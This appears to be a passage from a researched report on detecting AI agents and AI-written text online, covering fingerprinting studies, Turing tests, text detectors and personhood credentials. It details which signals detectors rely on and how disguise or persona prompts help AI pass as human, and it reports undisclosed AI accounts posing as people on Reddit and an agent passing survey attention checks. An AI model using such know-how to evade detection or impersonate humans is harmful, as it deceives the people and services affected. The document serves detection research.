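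A script on the page can also collect details of the visitor's browser and computer, such as fonts, screen size and processor count, which together form the browser fingerprint. This helps detect hosted agents because a deployer's machines tend to look alike. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found in tests that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, a combination that would be unusual on a patient's own computer.

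Neither kind of evidence helps much if the agent runs in the patient's own browser. The connection then comes from her home, and the fonts and screen size are those of her laptop, just as if she were booking the appointment herself. If the clinic blocked that combination, it would lock her out too. Wang and colleagues got an identical browser fingerprint from three agents running on the same Mac: OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Browser Use.

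That leaves the behavioural fingerprint, the pattern of typing, scrolling, pointer movement and timing in a session. The same script on the page can record it.

### Seven agents and 56 students

For FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus and the open-source Skyvern, each completed 1,000 runs divided among the tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. That would give 504 human sessions, but the dataset has 546.

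The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the other 20%. It labeled each session as either one of the seven agents or a person.

| Evidence | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behavioural fingerprint | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The browser score is low mainly because the classifier confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude with one another. It rarely misclassified people, but the test made this easy because the local agents ran on three laboratory computers and the students used their own. The classifier never had to tell a student from an agent on the student's own laptop. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may still share browser fingerprints in practice.

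Behaviour works much better, and typing is a large part of the reason. Three of the agents (ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet) pasted their text. Claude normally filled in a field without pressing any keys, though it switched to typing when the forum task told it to. The agents that did type were far faster than any person:

| Visitor | Average gap between keys | Average time a key is held down |
|---|---|---|
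| Students | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

The students also typed much less regularly. The gaps between their key presses had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent in the table.

People usually scroll smoothly, whereas the agents moved the page in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the part they needed in no measurable time, probably because they read the page's underlying code and knew where it was. Others scrolled down in short bursts, which would make sense if they looked at a new screenshot after each one. The students scrolled further and for longer than most agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them in both. The pointer was a simpler signal, because a student's pointer travelled across the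 screen to a button, while an agent's appeared on the button at the moment of the click.

Wang and colleagues also ran the agents against Cloudflare's free bot controls, which stopped only one of the seven, Manus. Manus was probably stopped because it identified itself, since it is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The result shows that a small site can't rely on the free product to stop undeclared agents. It is a weaker basis for comparing Cloudflare with FP-Agent, because FP-Agent had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of these agents on the same website, and the Cloudflare settings were designed mainly for crawlers. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid product.

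### What 109 human sessions can prove

The perfect score for the combined evidence means that the classifier made no errors on about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the 546. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 109, or 2.8%. Suppose a clinic's website has 10,000 visits, 100 of them from agents. At that rate, a detector that caught every agent would also flag about 272 human visits, and its precision would be 27%.

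Even this limit is too optimistic, because the rule requires independent trials and each student contributed several sessions. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers kept all of a student's sessions on the same side of the split. If they divided a student's sessions between training and testing, the classifier was trained on data from most of the students, and the test is weak evidence of how well it works on strangers. If they kept each student's sessions together, the test covered only about 11 students, and a detector that fails for up to 24% of people could plausibly make no errors on a group that small.

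The true error rate is probably much lower for people who type and use a mouse in the ordinary way, because the gap between 10 and 120 milliseconds is so large. Kang and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested their classifier on 30 people, leaving each person out of the training data in turn, and it recognised all 30 as human from their behaviour. With only 30 people tested, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

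FP-Agent was also tested on the same tasks it had trained on, an advantage a real detector wouldn't have. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 using behaviour alone fell to 0.63–0.80. Adding the browser fingerprint raised it to 0.93–0.97. But the agents' fingerprints came mostly from a few machines that appeared in both training and testing, so they would help less in detecting an agent on a patient's laptop.

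Another limitation is that detection from behaviour alone took about three minutes to reach its best score, and most agents finished their tasks within three minutes. A site that wants to stop a booking has to decide earlier, with less evidence. With both kinds of evidence, the score levelled off after about one minute.

Finally, FP-Agent has only eight classes, seven for specific agents and one for humans. It would have to put any other agent into one of these, possibly the human one. Wang and colleagues think the differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents, which is plausible for agents whose pointers jump, but they didn't test this.

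### Why a third class helped

Many detectors have only two classes, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors on human sessions and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of these sessions as human. The fourth, which used a method called XGBoost, classified none as human.

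The gap disappeared when Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third class and retrained the detectors. Three types of detector, each trained and tested ten times on different random samples, made no mistakes about agents. They conclude that a detector with only two classes can't represent web traffic from three kinds of visitor.

That explanation is only partly convincing. The two-class detectors were trained on no agent sessions, while the three-class detectors were trained on about 700. The paper acknowledges that a two-class detector trained with agents labelled as bots would catch them, so the training examples probably account for most of the difference. The third class is still useful because it lets the clinic admit a patient's agent while blocking a scraper.

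The human sessions are a further weakness. They come from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, which involve a mouse but no typing or scrolling. The agents did ten ordinary web tasks, so a detector could score well by learning that visitors who type are agents. The researchers removed every measurement tied to the type of task, and the detectors still recognised all the agents. The detectors can therefore work without cues as obvious as typing, but mouse movement also depends on the task. Someone solving a visual puzzle moves the mouse almost constantly, while a patient reading about a skin condition may not touch it for a minute. The researchers agree that the method needs testing on people doing the same tasks as the agents.

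### The trace comes from the automation software

An AI model outputs the next action, and automation software carries it out in the browser as clicks and text, without physical key presses. In the Munich study this software was Playwright, which many agents use.

Choudhary and colleagues removed measurements from their detector one by one and found that two were enough: how often the browser reports pointer movement, and how much the length of a click varies. A person using a mouse produces a stream of small movements and clicks of uneven length. Playwright sends the browser a command to click, so most of that stream is missing. The researchers had expected timing to reveal agents, because an agent pauses while the model works out a plan and then acts in a quick burst. But the detector still caught every agent without the four measurements designed to capture that rhythm.

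FP-Agent's typing results have a similar explanation. Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 9.5 milliseconds between Skyvern's key presses, which reflects the 10-millisecond gap set in Skyvern's published code.

These detectors therefore don't really detect AI. A simple script that uses Playwright to reload the booking page should leave much the same traces as Claude does. The Munich detectors did separate agents from bots, but the researchers generated the bot sessions from statistical assumptions, so they never tested the detectors on real scripts like this one.

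A detector can also become outdated without any change in the AI. An update to widely used automation software could alter the fingerprints of many agents at once. Tests of ChatGPT's agent may already show such differences. It pasted its text in Wang and colleagues' tests but typed it character by character in those of Kang and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions or set-ups, but a clinic can't control which version or set-up visits its website. Choudhary and colleagues tested their detector only on Claude with Playwright, and they expect it to fail on agents that work through quite different software.

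Within that set-up, disguise didn't help the agents avoid detection. The detector missed none of 1,274 sessions across four levels of disguise, so the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.24% if the sessions are treated as independent. The paper also reports no misses in 22,990 predictions, but that figure deserves less weight because it counts the same 2,299 sessions ten times. Of those sessions, 1,025 were undisguised, and most of these were also used as training data.

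### Which agent and which model

A site that has concluded a visitor is an agent may also want to know which AI model is behind it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model from its behavior. They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon, all through the same automation software, and recorded 41 measures of timing, clicks, scrolling and navigation.

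The often-quoted 96% is the F1 for the easiest model to recognise, on one set of tasks. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, while guessing would give about 7%. Models can therefore be told apart when the software stays the same, mainly by the time between their actions.

The trace no longer identifies the model when the automation program changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and a second program. Classifiers trained on one program and tested on the other scored between 10% and 21%, where guessing would score 17%. Training on both programs brought scores back to between 74% and 81%. A site's operator therefore needs examples of each model running with each program. The examples must also come from the site's own pages, because classifiers trained on Wikipedia scored only 30% on Amazon, and those trained on Amazon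 scored 26% on Wikipedia.

Disguise had a temporary effect here. One method cut the score from 92% to 44%, but retraining on disguised sessions raised it to 96%.

Models that the classifier wasn't trained on are even harder to identify. The researchers left one model out of training at a time and tested whether the classifier could tell that its sessions came from an unfamiliar model. For most models, it did somewhat better than chance. For Seed-2.0-Lite, which had a score of 96% when included in training, it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. Apparently, the classifier can mistake an unfamiliar model for another one even if it would recognise that model easily after training on it.

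Kang and colleagues tried to identify agents rather than models, and compared four kinds of evidence. They ran each of their six agents 30 times and added the 30 people and three conventional crawlers. These are some of their F1 scores:

| Evidence | Overall | People | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| How the browser sets up the connection | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
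| Request headers | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The connection and the headers were useless for identifying Gemini because it looks almost the same as Claude and ChatGPT at that level. The high scores for people are misleading because all 30 participants used the researchers' laptop, which the classifier may have learned to recognise. When the researchers removed the traits most closely tied to a particular device or network, the connection's score for people fell to 0.84, while the headers' score stayed at 0.94.

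The perfect score for behaviour is also partly due to the test site. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern all skipped the last of the five scenarios in every run, and the classifier's measurements included which pages a visitor had opened. A clinic's website has no equivalent page, so the classifier could not use this difference there.

Even if the clinic identifies the agent correctly, it may not know whom to contact. "ChatGPT Agent" points to OpenAI, but anyone can download and run Browser Use, and thousands of companies may build on the same model. Lugoloobi and colleagues are more worried about how a malicious site might use the information. A site that knows which model an agent runs on can choose an attack known to work on that model and show normal pages to everyone else. The agent's user would have no sign that the site had identified it.

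### Patients who look like agents

Behavioural detection assumes that people type and move a pointer, but some people do neither. A blind patient may navigate with a screen reader and a keyboard, which produces few pointer movements. Someone who dictates may enter a whole sentence at once, with no key presses. In FP-Agent, whether a paste event occurred was the most important measurement, yet people paste passwords and addresses every day, and password managers fill in fields for them.

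None of the studies reports results for users of assistive technology. The participants in FP-Agent were undergraduates, and everyone in the Munich data could solve a visual puzzle with a mouse. An average false-positive rate could easily hide a high error rate among users of assistive technology. If 18 of a clinic's 900 patients use such technology and the detector flags all of them and no one else, its overall false-positive rate is only 2%, which is within the 2.8% limit from FP-Agent's test. A clinic that blocked flagged visitors would then turn away disabled patients in particular.

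Sessions that a person and an agent share pose a different problem. The patient might sign in herself, let the agent find an appointment and fill in the form, then take over to pay. The experiments used only sessions that were entirely human or entirely automated, so it is unclear how their detectors would classify hers. Suppose she types 20 characters with gaps of 120 milliseconds and the agent types 180 with gaps of 5. The average gap is 16.5 milliseconds, which matches neither of them. The median is 5 milliseconds, the same as the agent's gap, so a site that used the median would treat her as a machine while she enters her card details.

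Labelling each step separately would be better, because the clinic mostly needs to know who entered the medication list or approved the deposit, but each step contains less evidence. If a detector using behaviour alone needs about three minutes to reach its best score, a payment form that takes 20 seconds gives it little evidence. Cloudflare's bot scores apply to single requests, which avoids giving the whole visit one label, but a single request contains almost no information about how somebody types.

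Field data could show how often these errors happen, which the four studies can't because they ran in controlled settings. A company like Cloudflare sees real visitors, including people who use screen readers and people who take over from their agents halfway through. It would still need to know whether a person or an agent was in control for a sample of visits, for instance from volunteers who record when their agent is in control. Until such figures exist, a site has good reason to respond to a flag with a question or an extra confirmation rather than a block.

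### Recording everyone to find a few

If 1% of sessions come from agents, a site has to record the behaviour of 99 people for every agent it examines. Some of those people will be typing sensitive information, such as the reason for a medical appointment. Few will know that a script is timing their key presses, even where the law requires their consent.

The recordings of typing and pointer movements can also identify people. FP-Agent takes its typing measurements from TypeNet, a system for keystroke biometrics, and its pointer measurements from a system that verifies users by how they move a mouse. Both systems rely on differences between people, so the irregular rhythm that shows a visitor is human may also help identify that person.

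Kang and colleagues describe a study by Crichton and colleagues that followed the browsing behaviour of more than 150,000 people over two years. The patterns changed slowly, and people lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. Behaviour combined with browser fingerprints identified individuals among 100,000 users with an F1 of 0.87. One clinic sees much less of a person's browsing than the study recorded. A company that runs detection scripts on thousands of sites could see far more than a clinic, and could link a patient's visits to different sites even if she had deleted her cookies and never signed in.

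Removing names and addresses doesn't fully protect the people recorded. Wang and colleagues obtained the students' consent, hashed their network addresses and switched off the scripts that collect identifying details. They also published the recorded sessions, including the students' typing and pointer movements, so that others could check their work. Anyone with another recording of the same student could try to match the two.

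A detector may not need that much detail. Choudhary and colleagues used only two measurements per session, the rate of pointer movement and the variation in click length, and caught every agent in their tests without mistaking any people for agents. Those measurements reveal far less about a patient than a full recording of her visit. But the tests covered only one AI model working through one automation program, and a site that wants to recognise more kinds of agent will probably have to collect more data about every visitor.

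## Telling people from AI by their words, and proof of personhood

Checking typing and pointer movements for signs of an agent requires running a script in the visitor's browser. A forum member reading a reply, or a researcher reading survey answers, usually sees only the text.

### How well people can tell

The standard experiment is the Turing test, in which a person chats by text and then judges whether the partner is human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave participants five minutes with one partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. As detectors of AI, they had a recall of 46% and a false-positive rate of 33%. If 100 of a forum's 1,000 members were AI, judges with these rates would flag 46 of them along with 297 people. That is a precision of 13%, only slightly better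 than the 10% from picking members at random.

A year later, the same researchers let 284 participants compare a person and an AI side by side. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 of these five-minute games:

| AI system | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
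| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

The character GPT-4.5 played was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Playing it doubled the model's score, so people are worst at spotting an AI when its operator has taken some trouble to deceive them. The judges picked out ELIZA 77% of the time, so they weren't simply guessing. But in 61% of games they made small talk, which isn't a very good test. They did best when they said something odd or tried to override the AI's instructions, and few forum members would do either to a stranger.

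*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the exercise in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, the result is compatible with judges being right between about a third and two thirds of the time when they choose. Judges became more confident with more conversation, but not much more accurate. They were undecided in 24% of all assessments during the games and 8% of the final ones, while the share of correct choices rose from 49% to 52%.

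Frequent chatbot use may help people recognize longer AI-generated texts. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) calls such people "accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text". In the 2025 Turing test, by contrast, how often judges used chatbots made no consistent difference to their accuracy. The conversations in that test had a median of eight messages, which provide far less evidence than an article.

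### A forum and a survey

In the best-known case outside the laboratory, researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used undisclosed AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards.

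In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI was behind the comments. Users who suspected AI could have stopped replying without saying so, which weakens this evidence. Still, nobody stopped the experiment during the months it ran, on a forum whose members enjoy examining arguments.

Online surveys have a similar problem. Many include attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "strongly agree" on one line, to catch people who click without reading. An AI model that reads every word can easily pass these checks. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported that an AI agent he had built passed 99.8% of them.

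Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that software can copy someone's tone and speech patterns from very little recorded data, which makes voice checks for account access unsafe. They also doubt that asking someone on a video call to move their head, as US government guidance then advised, proves the video is live. A company that filters out AI voices would also block some real people, such as a man they describe who lost his fluent speech after a medical incident and now talks through an AI copy of his own voice.

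### What software can tell from a text

*Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of false positives among non-native academic writers, sorts 13 public AI-text detectors into three groups by how they work. Detectors in the first group measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable. Those in the second use language-model probabilities in more elaborate ways, for instance by comparing those of two models. Those in the third learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Pangram, a commercial detector, belongs to the third group.

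The best commercial detectors now rarely label a whole human-written text as AI-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 and an open detector on 20,100 web pages from a control period when AI text should have been almost absent. Pangram flagged two pages, and the open detector flagged 1,593. At those rates, a forum with 100,000 human posts would get about 10 false alarms from Pangram and about 7,900 from the open detector, assuming that posts resemble web pages.

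*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports no errors by Pangram or a rival, GPTZero, on 200 human texts. By the rule of three, that test alone can't exclude a false-positive rate as high as 1.5%. The 20,100 pages are much stronger evidence.

A detector with few false alarms can still miss many AI texts. On AI texts in languages other than English, Pangram 4 had a recall of 71% and the open detector 36%. A forum in Finnish or Swahili may therefore not get the performance advertised for English.

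A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release, so practically any flag was an error. Both detectors made very few errors with the label "AI". They also have a "mixed" label for texts that seem partly AI-written. When the researchers counted "mixed" as AI use and accepted low-confidence results, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold. Schools and forums will probably see mixed texts most often, because many people write a draft and let AI polish it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, reports that detectors do badly when segments are short, authorship alternates or a person has edited the AI's sentences.

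### Writers whom detectors mistake for machines

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. As *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, on average, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors wrongly flagged more of them, which suggests they were reacting to plain, predictable wording.

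Those detectors are several generations old, and the figure of more than half shouldn't be applied to today's commercial products. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports a reply from Turnitin, which sells detection to schools, that it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. If so, a student with a 2,000-word essay is at less risk, but most forum comments and survey answers are below the minimum. The same paper describes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. An accused writer may also find an AI detector's result harder to dispute than a plagiarism checker's, because she gets only a score and no source text to compare with her own.

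Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss some deception. Adler and colleagues give the example of a network of AI accounts that repost only what real people have written, choosing whatever supports one political agenda. The accounts give the false impression of a crowd of supporters, but the detector would find only human writing.

### Google's sign-in prompt

When behaviour and words no longer reliably separate people from machines, a service can ask visitors to prove they are human. CAPTCHAs used to be the compromise between detection and privacy, because they tested visitors without asking who they were. Mozilla (2026), the maker of Firefox, writes that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do.

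On 3 August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Sign In To Verify Searches Are Human (Not Captcha)* reported that Google had shown a user a new prompt. After he clicked past the first few pages of results in Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode, Google asked him to sign in "to verify you're a human and see more results".

In *Why staying anonymous online could get much harder as AI bots multiply*, Shivam sees the test as a sign of a wider shift from checking behaviour to verifying identity. An account is harder to produce in bulk than a solved puzzle, and it persists, so a service can keep a record of how its owner behaved. Shivam expects anonymous browsing to survive but become slower and more annoying than signed-in browsing.

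The evidence for this case is thin. The report relied on one user's screenshot, its author couldn't reproduce the prompt, and Google hadn't said how widely it was running the test. Four weeks later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) described another test, in which the visitor waits a few seconds and clicks "Continue" without signing in. Google seems to be trying several methods, and it may never adopt the sign-in.

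Google's login prompt is still a useful example because a login reveals much more about a user than Google needs to know, and it is weak evidence that the user is a person. A patient who searches for a rash in a private window may be trying to keep the search out of her account, and the prompt asks her to give up that privacy. Journalists researching sensitive topics have the same problem. An agent that can use the patient's browser may be able to search while she is signed in, and a fraudster can open many accounts.

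### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is meant to supply only that smaller piece of information. Under Adler and colleagues' definition, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can use it to trace its holder from one service to another, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

They describe several designs. In one, the patient from the booking example would use it like this:

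1. **Enrolment.** She shows the issuer some evidence that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, such as a passport. The issuer notes that this passport has been used.
2. **Keys.** Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. The secret key stays on her phone.
3. **Proof.** A forum asks whether she is a person. Her phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that she holds the secret key to some entry on the list without showing which entry.
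4. **Pseudonym.** Her phone also combines the secret key with the forum's name to produce a code, and proves that it did so correctly. The forum stores the code.

The last step can be written as:

pseudonym = *f*(secret key, name of service)

The function *f* always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the key. If she tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone produces the same code and the forum refuses. If she joins a support group for people with skin disease, the group's different name produces an unrelated code, so the two services can't match the two codes. Nobody can recompute the code by guessing the key, whereas they could recompute a hashed email address by guessing the address.

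The pseudonym does link her visits within one service by design, because otherwise the forum couldn't enforce a ban. The forum could also allow each person three accounts rather than one, as long as it can count them.

The protection covers only the credential. Adler and colleagues stress that services can still track people through their browsers, and a patient who types her name into both sites makes it possible to link her activity on them. The issuer could also make her identifiable by recording when it added each key to the list, if it knows who enrolled at that moment.

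Lost phones are a harder problem, because an issuer that doesn't know which key belongs to whom can't cancel a stolen one. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that a stolen credential soon stops working. But a new key also produces new pseudonyms, so renewing a credential frees its holder from any bans unless the design carries the old secret over. An issuer that records which key belongs to whom can easily replace a lost one, but this gives users less privacy.

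The paper recommends having several issuers, so that no single one can decide who counts as a person online. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open three accounts, which is tolerable when the alternative is thousands. Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID. The paper states that it endorses no particular system.

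### Who learns what, and who is left out

The main candidates differ in what they use as evidence, and not all of them prove personhood in the strict sense.

| Basis | What the issuer learns | What the website learns | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Who she is, but not where she uses the credential | That she holds a valid credential, and her pseudonym there | People without documents |
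| Iris scan | A code computed from her eyes | The same | People who can't reach a scanner, refuse one or get a false match |
| Device attestation | That her device is genuine and runs approved software | That a trusted issuer accepted the device | People with other hardware or unapproved software |
| Privacy Pass token | That she passed a test or holds an account | That a trusted issuer vouched for her | People who can't pass the test |
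| PACT (proposed) | Little new, since she is already its customer | Whether she is within the site's limit | People with no suitable account, though they can fall back on a CAPTCHA |

**Government documents** are hard to obtain in bulk, and many passports contain a chip that software can check. Private issuers can therefore base credentials on them without running their own identity checks. But Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identification. Refugees may also struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look like the work of bots.

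**Iris scans** don't require identity documents. World ID's scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and turns the iris pattern into a code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everyone has irises, but the comparison has to be extremely accurate. If 10 million people have enrolled and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10 million comparisons, a new applicant has a 63% chance of being wrongly rejected as a duplicate. Adler and colleagues add that error rates may differ between demographic groups, and that outsiders can't easily confirm that an individual scanner has no hidden functions, even if its maker publishes the design.

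**Device attestation** uses hardware that people already own. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022. The device proves to Apple that it is genuine, and a separate issuer gives it tokens that it presents to websites. Tatoris and Guerreiro, in *Private Access Tokens*, promised that this would remove nearly all CAPTCHAs for users of supported devices. Mozilla says the scheme protects privacy if the party checking the device and the token issuer don't collude, but objects that it lets manufacturers decide which software people may use to visit the web. It considers Google's Web Environment Integrity, which was abandoned in 2023, worse because it would have let websites block any browser they hadn't approved. Attestation also doesn't show that a person is using the device, and someone with fifty phones would count as fifty people.

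**Privacy Pass**, introduced in 2018, spared users of the anonymous browser Tor from solving repeated CAPTCHAs. The browser generates a random number and disguises it. The issuer signs the disguised number, and the browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. The signed number serves as a token. A website can check the signature, but even with the issuer's help it can't find out who received the token. However, the scheme doesn't limit each person to one token, and a token earned by solving a CAPTCHA is weak evidence that its holder is human once bots can solve CAPTCHAs.

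### What PACT would add

Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) on 22 June 2026, together with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla's outline has three stages:

1. A site that already knows the patient, such as her VPN provider or a shop where she has an account, acts as an "Anchor". It gives her browser a few anonymous endorsements.
2. When she visits a new website, her browser trades an endorsement for a credential. The website, or a company that handles this for it, learns that the endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts but not from which.
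3. The credential contains a hidden counter. The website can raise it when she behaves well and lower it when she doesn't, without seeing its value or recognising her the next time. To cut her off, it declines to return an updated credential.

Hiding the Anchor matters because an endorsement from a debt adviser or an HIV clinic would itself be revealing. But it also means a website can't give more initial access to a visitor with a strong endorsement than to one with a weak one, so it has to set everyone's starting allowance with the weakest trusted Anchor in mind. If one Anchor becomes careless, the website will notice more abuse without knowing which Anchor is responsible. Mozilla wants to solve this with encrypted reports that reveal only totals for each Anchor.

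The partners describe the aim differently. Cloudflare's announcement describes sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" and proof that "a human is in the loop". Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet* likewise takes PACT to verify that a human is present, and objects that this won't help with agents acting on their own. But in Mozilla's outline, the Anchor can be a paid subscription, and a company that runs agents can be an Anchor for its own agents. This version establishes that the visitor has something an attacker can't cheaply copy ten thousand times. That proves less than personhood but is enough to limit mass abuse.

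A dating site or a survey firm needs more than that. A person with five subscriptions could collect endorsements from five Anchors, and PACT isn't designed to reveal that they belong to one person.

PACT was still only a proposal at the end of July, with nothing for websites to install. Search Engine Journal expects that turning such a coalition into a usable protocol will take years, and worries that a few infrastructure companies will get to decide who counts as human. Mozilla answers that each site chooses whom to trust, but that helps only if sites actually make the choice, which is as doubtful here as with lists of trusted agents. Some of the technology is further along. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a presentation on the hidden counter, that Cloudflare and Google are exploring the counter as a way to limit how much AI agents can do.

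### The dispute over iris scans

Regulators have resisted iris scanning more than any of the other methods. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that several governments had investigated or restricted Worldcoin, the project that created World ID, and that some had since lifted their restrictions.

Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it informed people poorly, scanned minors and gave people no way to withdraw consent. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for scans, reasoning that money can distort consent, particularly for people who badly need it. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

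Supporters reply that the system doesn't need anyone's name. According to Tools for Humanity, the Orb deletes its photographs after sending encrypted copies to the user's phone, and the system splits each iris code into pieces held by separate organisations, none of which can reconstruct it alone. Supporters also argue that the alternatives are worse, since without anonymous proof of personhood, people may end up having to show passports everywhere.

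Splitting the codes is a good protection against database theft, but it doesn't answer the objection about payment or settle what should happen when a person wants to leave. If the system erases every trace of her code, she can enrol again and hold a second credential, which defeats the limit of one per person. If it keeps enough to recognise her, it hasn't fully deleted her data. In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority ordered the project to offer deletion that complies with European law. The project appealed, arguing that the split codes are anonymous and so fall outside that law. That argument is difficult to defend, because the pieces exist so that the system can recognise the same eyes again.

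### A person exists, but who is typing?

None of these methods shows that the person who enrolled is the one acting now. Someone can pass a forum's check and then hand the account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the existing trade in which people are paid a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs for bots. They expect "authentication farms" to appear if credentials are easy to lend and services set no limits.

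They argue that a credential limits scale even when it can't prevent deception. Suppose a fraudster wants 10,000 accounts on a forum that allows one account per credential and accepts credentials from three issuers. Each person can open at most three accounts, so he has to recruit at least 3,334 people. If each of them wants £20, he pays about £67,000, or nearly £7 an account. A spammer who earns pennies per account would lose money at that price, but a scammer who expects to make £100 from each would still profit.

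Adler and colleagues also expect people to be reluctant to sell their only credential. This is probably true of the whole credential but much less true of a single account verified with it. Someone who will never use an American dating site loses nothing by verifying an account there and selling it. If the site bans the account, the ban doesn't follow her anywhere else, because her pseudonyms can't be linked. This unlinkability protects honest users' privacy, but it also makes it less risky to let someone else use an account.

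A service could ask for a fresh face or fingerprint check before each important action. This would make selling an account less practical, since the seller would have to be available for every check. It would also add work for everyone, and the account holder could still pass the check and then paste in AI-written text. None of this is a problem for the patient's booking agent, because the patient wants it to act for her and the clinic mainly needs to know that someone is answerable.

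On Reddit, a credential would have made it harder for a small research team to run many invented characters, but one of its members could still have posted AI-written arguments from a single verified account. A survey firm could use credentials to stop one operator from submitting a thousand responses, but they would not stop a thousand real panel members with valid credentials from each collecting the fee after letting an agent fill in the questionnaire.

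## Monitoring robots, drones and driverless cars in public places

Anyone can see that a drone or a delivery robot isn't a person, but it is harder to tell whose it is or whether it is doing what its operator intended. The United States has a detailed identification rule for drones, and other people's use of the resulting signals has changed how much it reveals.

### What a drone broadcasts

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast identifying information by radio. The rule took effect in September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024. According to an FAA guide for police, it covers all drones over 249 grams, as well as lighter ones flown under Part 107, the rules for commercial and other non-recreational flights.

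The FAA's *Remote ID Standard* lists what a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts from take-off to shutdown:

- an identifier, normally the drone's serial number;
- the drone's location, altitude and velocity;
- the location and elevation of the control station, which usually means the pilot;
- the time;
- whether there is an emergency.

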